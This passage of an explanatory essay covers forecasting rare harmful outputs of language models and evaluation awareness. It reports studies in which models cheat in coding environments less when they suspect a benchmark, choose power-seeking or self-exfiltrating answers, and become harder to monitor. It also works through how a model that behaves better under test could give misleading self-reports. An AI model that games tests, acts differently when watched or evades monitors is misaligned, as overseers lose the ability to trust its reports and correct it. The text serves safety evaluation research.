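5. For a deployment with $n$ queries, set $S=1/n$, solve for the score, $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert it back with $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

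The result is a forecast for the riskiest query among the $n$. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives the riskiest query a probability of 0.001 and the tenth riskiest a probability of 0.0001. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.75:

| Queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 |
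| 1,000,000 | 0.054 |

A test with one run per query would almost certainly have found nothing, but the forecast is that a deployment with a million queries will probably include one that elicits the behaviour about one time in 20. The behaviour can also become likely when many queries each have a small chance of eliciting it. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

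Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with up to 1,000 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions under the riskiest of many system prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not.

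The extrapolation uses only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew test and deployment queries from the same source. They also note that real attackers adapt to the model, which could produce queries far riskier than the extrapolation predicts.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to Wu and Hilton's small transformers in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one activation in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, higher threshold, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. At each step a program discards the activations that fail and makes varied copies of those that pass.

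They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's score depends on $u$, the true probability divided by the estimate:

$$u-\ln u-1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's proper scoring rule keeps the penalty for zero finite and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat the recombination of activations in the one-layer and four-layer models. With heavy penalties for underestimates, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination. A finite penalty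 for zero would also suit self-reports, since models often state exactly zero.

None of this yet gives a developer the probability that a deployed assistant will do something disastrous over a long conversation. Both studies of small transformers involve predicting only a single token, and Jones and colleagues mostly used short outputs or keywords as stand-ins for harmful answers.

### Models that notice the test

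The main objection to measurement is that a model may behave differently during a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognise an evaluation, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests before release and reports that agents are also becoming harder to oversee. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

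*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes a quick experiment which suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they consider that they might be being tested. In a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

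Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, when agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles partway through long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when observed. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

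These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the line in peralice's experiment both mentions a test and states that the test measures behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. A model's guess about what the evaluator wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognises a test. If so, test results can be too high or too low, and an evaluator can't correct them by always adding a safety margin.

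More runs don't help with this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations that it takes for tests and in 30% of all others, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be

$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.30=0.10.$$

If the model stated 10%, it would pass the check perfectly, and 300,000 runs would confirm the figure more firmly than 300. But the report would be wrong by 20 percentage points in real use, where the model never suspects a test.

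If the model accurately reported that it misbehaves 30% of the time in real use, the same check would reject the report. A developer who then rewarded reports for matching test results would train the model to report how it behaves in tests. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, since it rewards agreement with whatever outcomes the developer feeds into it. Output probabilities and activations recorded in tests have the same weakness.

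To get around the problem, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough that anything the model might receive in deployment has at least a tiny probability. An evaluator could then estimate the chance of a catastrophic act across the whole distribution. If the estimate were based on activations, nobody would need to find the input that makes the model behave as though it is unobserved. But their methods work only for single tokens in tiny models, so for now the approach is mainly a research programme and not ready to use as a check.

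A simpler option available to developers today is to measure behaviour in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and production directly. Jones and colleagues recommend building test sets from past usage, and they suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release so that developers can anticipate problems. Measuring real use captures the actual mix of situations and gives the model no artificial test to detect. But it happens after release, so a disastrous act will already have harmed someone by the time it is counted.

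### Who can run the checks

Repeated sampling requires only access to the model and enough money, though peralice tried only one change to the prompt because the runs were expensive. Outsiders can see output probabilities only if the developer provides them, and OpenAI had already withdrawn part of that access for one of its models in 2023. Evaluators need the weights to read activations. Sarfati and colleagues could read the GLM models' activations because the developer publishes the weights, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless its developer agrees.

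The comparison between tests and real use is the hardest for outsiders to make, because developers hold the records of real conversations. Hsu and Arnesen's study appeared on OpenAI's research blog. A public institute such as UK AISI can test a model before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release it, but there is no real use yet to compare them with. An evaluator would need access again after release to check whether the tests were representative.

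Outside evaluators need the right to publish their results as much as they need access to the model. If several teams test a model but the developer decides which results become public, the published rate can be as misleading as one the developer picked from its own tests. Users can rely on an outside measurement only if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one.
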